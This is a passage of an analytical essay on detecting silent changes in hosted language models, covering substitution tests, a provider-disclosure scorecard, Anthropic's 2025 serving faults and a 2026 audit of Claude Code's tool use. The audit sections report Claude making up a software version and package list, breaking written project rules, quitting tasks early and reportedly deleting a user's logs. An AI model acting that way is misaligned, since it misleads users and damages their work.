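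Providers can also block a test without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there, although its own API still accepted them. B3IT could not be used on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which contains the first output token.

### From an alarm towards a cause

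A test that reacts to any change is useful for detecting drift but can wrongly flag an honest relay. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, compared an official endpoint with itself under different system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. Model equality testing raised an alarm in 29 of 30 comparisons, which they count as false alarms because the model was the same. For the pharmacy, though, a new system prompt on the provider's side would be a real change and could explain the extra refusals. In Miao and colleagues' own test, some models also failed after minor changes to the prompt or settings.

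KBF avoids most of this by asking about obscure facts on which a model repeatedly gives the same answer, even if it is wrong. Answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted its recorded answers only 1.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for responses sold under its name on one relay platform. Across the altered prompts and settings, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 comparisons and caught all 60 substitutions. In a field audit, it flagged 7 of 28 relay endpoints.

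An investigator could use the two kinds of test together. If logprob tracking and KBF both detect a change, the likely cause is a different model. If only logprob tracking does, the model is probably much the same, and a new prompt, new hardware or light retraining becomes more likely. These results would narrow the list of causes but not establish which one is responsible, and Fang and colleagues say that explaining the mismatches they found on real endpoints requires independent evidence.

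*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives a reason to keep the two kinds of test separate. Tests for substitution pool many responses to average out variation within one model, but an operator may be looking for that variation at an endpoint where the provider believes it is still serving the same model.

Some endpoints vary so much that alarms stop being informative. In November 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm at nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable. An alarm at DeepInfra in the week that refusals rose would therefore be very weak evidence about the cause.

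Investigators learned the cause in two cases. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. One of the eight changes B3IT detected matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which showed that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Both explanations came from the providers, and further testing from outside could not have revealed the failed machine.

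### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall examined how much of this information is public. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions about a provider's version names, changelogs, safety reports and related practices. The nine model providers scored 44.4% of the available points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
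|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to tie a response to the version in the safety report | 0 of 9 |

Changelogs cover new models better than changes to existing ones. Only three or four of the nine providers document changes in a version's behaviour (the paper gives both figures). Providers disclose even less about their chatbots, and none of the seven that run one discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

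OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which snapshot produced the results. Even if it did, customers would have to trust the model name in each response, because they cannot check the weights, system prompt or filters behind it.

The host Replicate shows that a partial solution is feasible. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. It also keeps old versions available, which an investigator could use for a replay.

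Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score when questions about chatbots were excluded, explicitly bans benchmarking.

One rater assigned the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so a second rater might have judged borderline cases differently. The scorecard also measures only what outsiders can verify, so a provider with a low score may keep excellent internal records. Neither limitation much weakens the finding that no provider lets customers trace a response to a tested version, because the researchers searched for counterexamples.

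#### EU rules and proposed triggers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and includes duties on transparency and monitoring after release. A Code of Practice adds detail on documentation and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", without clearly defining either word. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Changing a filter, system prompt or router could double the pharmacy's refusals while using almost no computing power.

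Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger instead:

- **Capability:** a large shift in benchmark results or refusals on a fixed set of tests, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full safety re-evaluation.
- **Drift:** a measurable shift in responses to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- **Component:** a change to any part of the system layer, such as a system prompt or router, would require a public log entry within a fixed time.

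They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they warn that providers might tune models to the reference tests while behaviour outside those tests drifts.

The component trigger would help most with attribution. Capability and drift triggers would mainly confirm that behaviour had changed, which cheap monitoring can often do already. A dated log of components would let an investigator match an alarm to a particular change, as the B3IT researchers did with Together AI's changelog. If several components changed on the same day, working out how much each contributed would still require a replay with hybrid systems, which only the provider could run.

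## Three serving faults in Claude, August to September 2025

On 17 September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which gives dates and some rates for three faults that had made Claude's answers worse since early August. The postmortem attributes the whole decline to serving infrastructure. The model names stayed the same throughout, so a customer who checked only the version would have seen no change.

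The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers, and Anthropic does not explain why. One programmer in the Hacker News thread *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) guessed that the servers saved memory in ways that worsened answers to short prompts.

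The second fault came from a 25 August misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The third fault began at almost the same time and sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

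| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8%, later 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| Stray characters | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Missing top token | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | Not published |
| Missing top token | Opus 3 (probable) | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Not published |

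The end date for the first fault is the day Anthropic deployed its fix. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* (2025).

### How the most probable token went missing

Claude picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. Anthropic keeps only enough candidates to reach a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, which prevents nonsensical choices. The software therefore has to rank tokens by probability at every step. Sorting all the tokens is slow because Claude is spread over tens of chips or more.

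The trouble started with a mismatch between two number formats. Claude's token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, may convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. PyTorch's *precision tutorial* shows that a 32-bit number can hold 1.00390625, which becomes 1.0 in the 16-bit format. Suppose one operation finds in 32 bits that the highest token score is 1.00390625, and the next keeps every token that scores at least that much but reads the scores in 16 bits. It reads the best token's score as 1.0, so the software discards that token. This is a simplified example of the kind of mismatch Anthropic describes.

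In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, where it should always choose that token, and they added a workaround. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to the mismatch, and they rewrote the sampling code to remove it. They also took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

But the workaround had been hiding a different fault in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds most of the k most likely tokens without sorting every token. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes a TPU method that divides the candidates into buckets, takes the best one from each bucket and sorts only those. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the first two share a bucket, a search for the top two returns the 60% and 10% tokens. The documentation for JAX, Google's numerical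 library, gives a default target of finding 95% of the true top k.

The most likely token always ranks first in its bucket, so a correct version never drops it. The compiled version sometimes dropped it, returning completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. If the model gives 90% to the right word, 6% to a second and 4% to a third, and the right word is dropped, the system picks the second word 60% of the time.

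The fault was also very hard to reproduce. It depended on batch size, which changes with traffic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before or after, and with whether debugging tools were on. An engineer who replayed a bad request on a test server with little traffic could easily get a good answer and wrongly conclude that the serving software was working correctly.

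Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. The postmortem also cites user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Engineers investigated Sonnet 4 at length but could not reproduce the fault, and they rolled back the change there as a precaution. It is still unknown whether the fault contributed to Sonnet 4's problems.

A unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code, might have caught the top-k bug earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of such tests. One could have run the operation at many batch sizes and checked that the result always included the largest number. Anthropic fixed the bug by switching to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use. The switch slightly changes which unlikely tokens the system considers.

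### How 0.8% of requests can reach 30% of users

About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. That looks hard to reconcile with a fault that at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. But if each message has an independent chance p of going wrong, the chance that at least one of n messages does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.8% and n at 45, this comes to 30%. In the worst hour, on 31 August, p was 16%, so two messages were enough for a 29% chance.

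The calculation fails because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. If every user has one conversation of 45 messages, we can compare independent routing with the extreme case in which the first message determines the server for the whole conversation.

| Routing | Users with at least one misrouted message | Misrouted messages per affected user |
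|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 1.2 |
| Completely sticky | 0.8% | 45 |

Both rows have the same per-request rate, and both average 0.36 misrouted messages per user. With fully sticky routing, a user would need 45 separate conversations to reach a 30% risk. Real users had many conversations over a month, during which the rate also rose, so the published 30% is plausible. That figure does not distinguish users who had one bad reply from users who lost a day's work.

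Programmers argued about this on Hacker News. One thought a single degraded message hardly mattered, and another replied by quoting the passage about sticky routing. The first wanted Anthropic to publish the full distribution, which would have settled the matter. A third suspected that the 30% was a share of all users, including people who rarely opened the program. If a third of those users had been inactive, the share among active users would be 45%.

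Stickiness also makes sampling much less reliable. About 80 of 10,000 independently sampled requests would be misrouted. If the 10,000 came from 222 complete conversations, each on one server, the chance of finding no misrouted requests would be 17%. Engineers who tried a few new conversations would nearly always have seen normal behaviour.

An affected user could also have mistaken the cause. Starting a new conversation would usually have moved the user to an unaffected server and improved the answers, but it would also be expected to help if the problem were "context rot", the decline in a model's performance as a conversation gets long. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that some people did blame context rot, or users' increasingly complex code.

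### What delayed the diagnosis

Complaints alone were weak evidence at first. Users had also complained in August 2024 that Claude was less helpful. Anthropic said then, in a statement Willison reproduced, that an initial investigation had found no widespread issue and that neither the model nor the way it was served had changed. A year later, Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the new incident was notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

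Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured that kind of noise on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same 25,282 benchmark questions again, then repeated them with different serving software, fewer chips or older chips. None of these changes should affect quality, yet between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched from right to wrong or the reverse. When nothing has really changed, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two runs of N questions is

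√(share of answers that switched / N)

which is about 0.1 percentage points here. On a larger Llama model, the paired test found a real loss of 0.3 points, using more than 20,000 questions.

If misrouted answers were wrong 10 percentage points more often than usual, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would lower overall accuracy by 0.08 points, less than one standard error even on a benchmark of that size. A rate of 16% would lower it by 1.6 points, which the benchmark would detect easily, provided its questions went through the same router as customers' requests. Questions sent straight to a correctly configured server would not be affected by the fault. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and cites the routing error as an example of what these tests should catch.

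Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. Detailed reports from users supplied some of the missing information. The stray characters were probably the easiest symptom to trace, because a program can search for Thai text in replies to English questions. Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process.

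#### One explanation at a time

Because the faults overlapped, finding one cause did not end the complaints. On 29 August, Anthropic announced that a rollout of its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for some requests between 25 and 28 August, and that it had already rolled back the change for that model. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves the notice. The explanation was correct, but Sonnet 4 was still producing stray characters, and the misrouting of its requests was about to get much worse.

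Anthropic's next notices, collected in *Model output quality* (2025), described two more resolved faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. For Sonnet 4, the rollback was on 2 September and the routing fix on 4 September, so it would be hard to tell how much each contributed to any improvement that week.

A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more short requests to the long-context servers, causing a sharp rise in complaints that day. Nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the two. New weekly usage limits had also just begun, which gave users another reason to be angry. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) found that the share of Reddit posts complaining of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1 in August. The paper attributes the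 more hostile mood to both the fault in Opus 4.1 and the limits, so a count of angry posts could not have isolated the effect of the load-balancing change.

That change and the original routing error also multiplied each other's effects. If load balancing would have done no harm without the error, Shapley's rule attributes 8.4 of the 16 percentage points in the worst hour to the error and 7.6 to load balancing, but correcting only the error would have removed all 16.

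### Other hosting platforms as a comparison group

Customers can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected fewer than four requests in a million on Vertex. Neither platform had the other two faults. Vertex was therefore an almost unaffected comparison group for the same model.

Suppose the share of coding sessions with a serious error rose from 4% to 7% on Anthropic's service and from 4% to 4.5% on Vertex. The half-point rise on Vertex is an estimate of the rise that would have happened anyway, for example because users everywhere had started harder projects. Subtracting it leaves 2.5 points to be explained by something specific to Anthropic's service. This assumes that the two groups of users would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if one is mainly companies and the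 other mainly individual subscribers.

An outsider could avoid that assumption by sending the same prompts to both platforms. Because of the sticky routing, each prompt should start a new conversation. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, the outsider would need about 370 conversations for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once, but at 16% only 18.

One programmer on Hacker News had used Claude Code through Vertex and never noticed a decline. This single report is weak evidence, since many people on Anthropic's own service noticed nothing either. But if a systematic comparison had found the decline only on Anthropic's service, it would have suggested that the fault was in Anthropic's servers, because both services used the same model and Claude Code program.

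### The suspicion that Anthropic was saving money

Comparing platforms cannot distinguish an accident from a deliberate cut in quality, because either could affect Anthropic's own service alone. Many users suspected a deliberate cut. According to The Decoder, some believed Anthropic was throttling Claude and others that it had switched to quantized models. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (I Like Kill Nerds, 2025), a developer noted that the decline overlapped with the new usage limits and asked for change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times.

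Anthropic replied that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026, users made the same accusation about a change in Claude Code, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports, and Anthropic gave a similar denial.

Anthropic did have a motive to lower quality. Its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged that it had capacity problems for much of July and August. Two of the three faults also came from attempts to make serving faster. A performance optimisation produced the stray characters, and approximate top-k was a shortcut. But inserting Thai words in English answers would not save money, and Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency to replace the shortcut. The published faults look much more like accidents of optimisation than a plan to lower quality. A separate, undisclosed cut remains possible,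 and nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic.

Outside tests could narrow the possibilities. Cutting quality in response to demand should make answers worse at busy hours, and one user on Hacker News reported a drop around noon on the American east coast. But the compiler fault depended on batch size, which also varies with traffic, so a daily pattern would not prove intent. The recovery dates are more informative. If the postmortem is right, the same tests run every day should show Haiku 3.5 improving around 4 September and Opus 3 only around 12 September. A general policy of saving money at busy times would not naturally produce those two dates.

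An outsider can also test for quantization if they have stored answers from before the suspected switch. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, a four-bit version of the small Llama model lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, which the paired test detected easily. One eight-bit version showed no loss. A public tracker such as *Did They Nerf Claude?*, which runs 50 science questions twice a day, would need to pool many runs to detect even the four-bit model's loss.

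## The change in Claude Code's tool use, January to April 2026

In early 2026, programmers again complained that Claude had got worse. The faults of 2025 had been in Anthropic's servers, but this time the faults Anthropic found were in a harness, Claude Code. Claude Code lets the model work on a program by calling tools such as Read, which opens a file, and Edit, which changes part of one. Fortune (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD, called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In early April she filed an audit of its behaviour as issue 42796 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Ben Vanik, whose logs the audit uses, also published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

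The audit covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files dated 30 January to 1 April. Claude analysed Vanik's data and wrote the text, so the figures need more checking than usual.

### Reads and edits

The main evidence is a change in the mix of tools Claude Code used. The audit's labels for its three periods are, in order, "good", "transition" and "degraded".

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
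|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reads, as a share of tool calls | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Edits, as a share of tool calls | 7.1% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| Edits without a recent read of the file | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude also began to replace whole files more often instead of changing a few lines. Tool calls are good evidence because the software records them exactly and nobody has to judge whether an answer was lazy. But they don't measure quality, since an agent that has already read a file can sensibly edit it without opening it again.

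The audit's conclusion that the model "stopped reading code before modifying it" is too strong. As a share of tool calls, reads fell by a third and edits more than doubled, so the ratio of reads to edits fell mainly because Claude edited more.

The figure of 33.7% is also easy to misread, because the audit looked for a read only in the "recent tool history". An entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code implies that, until 1 April, the Edit tool required an earlier Read of the same file, so many of these edits were probably to files that Claude had opened earlier in the session or had written itself. Longer sessions would raise the figure even if Claude worked in the same way. A larger context (the amount of text that the model can take in at once) would also raise it, because Claude has less need to reopen a file that is still in its context. On 13 March, Anthropic gave subscribers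 on its Max plan, which Vanik used, a context of a million tokens by default.

Claude Code can also hand research to subagents, which are other agents it starts. Subagents made 26% of Vanik's requests to the model in March. If the audit's counts left out the subagents' logs, more delegation would look like less reading. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes complaints that Claude Code was delegating tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected. Only the detailed logs showed when this happened.

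### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Laurenzo and Vanik blamed the change on reduced thinking, the reasoning that Claude writes before it acts. Between 5 and 12 March, the text of the thinking disappeared from the session files, but each block still had a signature, a coded string that the API attaches to it. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The audit therefore used signature length to estimate the length of the thinking in the 10,725 hidden blocks.

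| Period | Estimated median length of a thinking block |
|---|---|
| 30 January–8 February | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1–5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

The proposed mechanism is plausible. A model that thinks at length can plan which files to read, recall the project's rules and catch its own mistakes. With less thinking, it might take the easiest next step, such as editing immediately or asking whether to continue.

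Most of the fall happened while the thinking was still visible, so it doesn't depend on the estimate. The figures for later in March do depend on it, and nobody outside Anthropic could check whether signatures still tracked thinking once the text was no longer visible. The visible text also seems to have been only a summary of the model's reasoning. A shorter median block doesn't necessarily mean less thinking in total, because the model could have split the same reasoning into more blocks.

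The audit's main claim is that the hiding of thinking "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. But judging by its own figures, hiding the text seems to have had little effect on the thinking. During working hours, the median thinking block had an estimated 553 characters before 8 March and 589 afterwards.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking at busy times. The audit found some support for this in the hourly medians, which differed by a factor of 2.6 before 8 March and 8.8 afterwards. But the second figure depends on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks, and without them it is again 2.6. Thinking was shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what these users expected.

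### Anthropic's first reply

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the GitHub issue and copied the reply to Hacker News under the username bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not how much the model thought. He suspected that Claude had mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking when it analysed the logs. This objection doesn't apply to the February decline, because the thinking text was still available to measure then.

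He offered two other causes for that decline. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think instead of working to a fixed budget. On 3 March, it lowered the default effort, a setting that guides how much the model thinks, from high to medium. The audit dates the decline to late February, before the second change, so of the two only adaptive thinking could explain it.

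Some hours later, Cherny looked at five transcripts from another dissatisfied user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. Cherny reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a software version and a list of packages, and that it had been right on the turns where it reasoned deeply. He concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested a setting that turns adaptive thinking off.

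The feature was not supposed to work that way. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Claude "always thinks" at high effort and may skip thinking for very simple queries at medium. But the evidence is thin, because a user picked the five transcripts for having gone badly. The same user turned adaptive thinking off and soon posted more bad sessions, while another reported a huge improvement.

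### The three faults in the postmortem

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. It does not mention adaptive thinking.

| Change | Start | End | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
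| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because some users waited so long for an answer that the program seemed to have frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, but most of them kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to see.

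The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude lost its reasoning for that task too. It carried on working without a record of its reasons, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

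Users who returned to old sessions were the most exposed to this bug. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he wrote more prompts in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 of them open at the time. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Many staff were also using a different build from the public one.

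The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Claude Code's changelog has no entry for this instruction or for the clearing of old reasoning, so both were silent updates.

#### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic tested the brevity instruction for several weeks before releasing it and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, its engineers ablated the system prompt, removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations after each removal. On one evaluation, the brevity instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

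A loss of that size is hard to detect. If it means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it takes about 3,800 tasks per version, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. A broad search also produces false alarms. Twenty comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though they may have failed on the same tasks. Anthropic was still right to remove the line, because doing so had almost no downside.

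Removing one line at a time can also mislead when lines interact. Suppose a prompt has two instructions to be brief, and either one alone is enough to lower the score by 3 points. Removing one leaves the other in place, so the score doesn't change and both lines look harmless. If the score instead drops only when both are present, removing either one restores all 3 points, so each line seems to cause the whole drop by itself. Anthropic reports that its instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the second case may apply. Testing pairs of lines would reveal the interaction, but a 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs.

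### The dates

The audit's weekly series can be set against the dates of the known changes.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes in that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort; thinking begins to disappear from view |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Million-token context |
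| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that erased reasoning; Read stops resending unchanged files |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Edit accepts files viewed by other means |

The ratio fell by 4.7 between the weeks of 2 February and 30 March. It had already fallen by 3.5, to 2.8, in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change listed in Anthropic's postmortem. The changes in the postmortem therefore cannot have caused about three-quarters of the decline.

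The lower default effort may explain some of the rest, since the ratio fell from 3.2 to 2.2 over the two weeks around that change. But the ratio also moved by up to 0.5 from one week to the next when nothing on the list had changed, and Vanik may not have been using the default. The bug that erased reasoning had been live for only six full days when the logs end, and it could have raised or lowered the ratio, because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning may well reopen files. A change to the Read tool came one day after the bug, so these logs could hardly separate their effects. The brevity instruction came after the logs end.

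It is therefore fair for InfoQ to say that the reported symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, but the dates do not match. The postmortem may still be right about most of the complaints it was written to explain, many of which came from other people in March and April.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates much better, but not perfectly. If it had an immediate effect, most of the fall in the ratio should have come in the week of 9 February, when the ratio was still 5.2. The audit's good period also includes four days after the switch. Vanik may have installed the update late or kept old sessions running, and checking the logs for the model and version that handled each request could settle this. Opus 4.6 also had new weights, so a change that began with its launch might not have come from adaptive thinking.

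Neither account explains the first fall in the table. The ratio dropped 71%, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the next week. The audit counts both weeks as good, although the drop was proportionally as large as the later fall from 6.6 to 2.0 that led to the complaint. The 21.8 figure covers only three days of logs, so it may be little more than noise. Even so, the drop shows that the ratio could fall by more than two-thirds without anyone noticing a loss of quality.

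### Whether the work had changed

A programmer new to a codebase reads a lot and edits little, and later does the reverse. This could explain the fall from 21.8 and part of the fall in mid-February.

Vanik also started using Claude on a much larger scale. In February he ran one to three sessions at once, on two parts of a compiler project. In early March he ran five to ten or more at once, across ten projects. Going by the audit's percentages, the number of edits rose from about 1,160 in the good period (83 a day) to about 14,900 in the degraded period (930 a day).

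A shift toward easier tasks could produce the whole decline by itself. If Claude always made 12 reads per edit on research-heavy tasks and 1.5 on routine ones, its overall ratio would still fall as routine tasks became a larger share of the work.

| | Research-heavy edits per day | Routine edits per day | Reads per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 40 | 43 | 6.6 |
| March | 44 | 889 | 2.0 |

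The two rates are invented, but the totals match the audit's. This is the same covariate shift as in the pharmacy example, with tasks in place of customers' questions. It could also explain the shorter thinking, because under adaptive thinking the model adjusts how much it thinks for each task. Easier tasks would reduce both thinking and reading, so the fall in both is weak evidence that one caused the other.

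The dates also count against this explanation, at least for the first part of the decline, because according to the audit the expansion began in early March, after the ratio had reached 2.8. The kind of work may have changed sooner, but the audit doesn't break the ratio down by project or type of task, which would have been the obvious check. Easier work also doesn't explain as easily why Claude reportedly began to break the project's written rules, for example by using abbreviated variable names that the instructions ban. The audit gives examples of this but no rate.

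#### A thin baseline

Vanik writes that Claude deleted his January logs, which held much of his work. The baseline therefore comes from the logs that survived from two weeks in which, according to the audit's own evidence, the ratio was already unstable. Edits made during one task also resemble each other, so a few unusual tasks could have set the whole baseline. The 1,160 edits would be plenty if they were all independent, with a standard error of only 0.7 points on the 6.2%.

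Gaps in the early logs also undermine the audit's cost estimate. The audit counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of this 80-fold rise to a worse model repeatedly redoing its work. But the good period alone contains about 16,000 tool calls, more than ten for every request counted in all of February, which is hard to believe. The February count is probably far too low, and the true rise much smaller.

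#### A script that counts its own causes

The audit includes data from a script that Vanik wrote to stop Claude from quitting early. The script searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue", and tells the model to keep working if it finds one. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then.

The zero is weak evidence because the script did not exist yet and so could not have fired. Vanik also added each phrase after Claude had used it in a particular incident, so the list is fitted to the later failures. Running the script over the stored messages from February would give a fairer count, though it would miss any cases where Claude quit early but used different words. A better test would have people rate messages from both periods without knowing the dates. The totals are also unreliable, because the audit's categories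 add up to 149 but its daily counts add up to 176.

The script is itself a change to the harness. It tells Claude to fix any failing test, whoever caused the failure, which probably leads to more edits. The effect is likely to be small, because there were 173 interventions and thousands of edits.

Other measures of frustration have similar problems. The audit reports that the word "simplest" became 642% more common in Vanik's prompts, but going by its word counts, this is a rise from about four uses to about 19. The rise in interruptions, from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls, is better evidence because Vanik had to see something go wrong before stopping Claude, though it also depends on how patient he was.

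### A system prompt that asked for the simplest approach

Claude itself also used the word "simplest" more often, up from 2.7 to 4.7 times per 1,000 tool calls. The audit treats this as a sign of shallow thinking. A more direct explanation is that Claude Code's system prompt contained instructions to "Try the simplest approach first" and not to overdo it. Neither the audit nor Anthropic's postmortem discusses this explanation.

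On 2 April, a programmer published a script that rewrites eleven such instructions. *Claude Code Prompt Patcher* (roman01la, 2026) counts 15 to 20 passages in the prompt calling for minimal work and only three or four calling for thoroughness. The programmer tested Claude Code with the original and altered prompts on the same task, translating a 30,000-line physics engine into JavaScript. With the altered prompt, it wrote a third more code and kept more of the engine's methods. The programmer ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The script changed all eleven instructions together, so the test also cannot support the programmer's claim that three of them mattered most.

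It is less clear when Anthropic added the line. A copy of the prompt kept by Piebald AI (2026) shows it in the version of 20 March. If it was added in mid-February, it would be a serious alternative to adaptive thinking as an explanation for the change. If it was there in January, it cannot by itself explain a later change, although Opus 4.6 may have followed it more literally than the previous model did. Anyone with old copies of Claude Code can check when the line first appeared. Memories stored from earlier sessions can also alter an agent's choice of tools, and the audit did not check for those either.

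Anthropic has since moved away from this style of prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* says the company used to give Claude strong rules that were not always right, and now leaves more to the model's judgement.

### The replay that would decide

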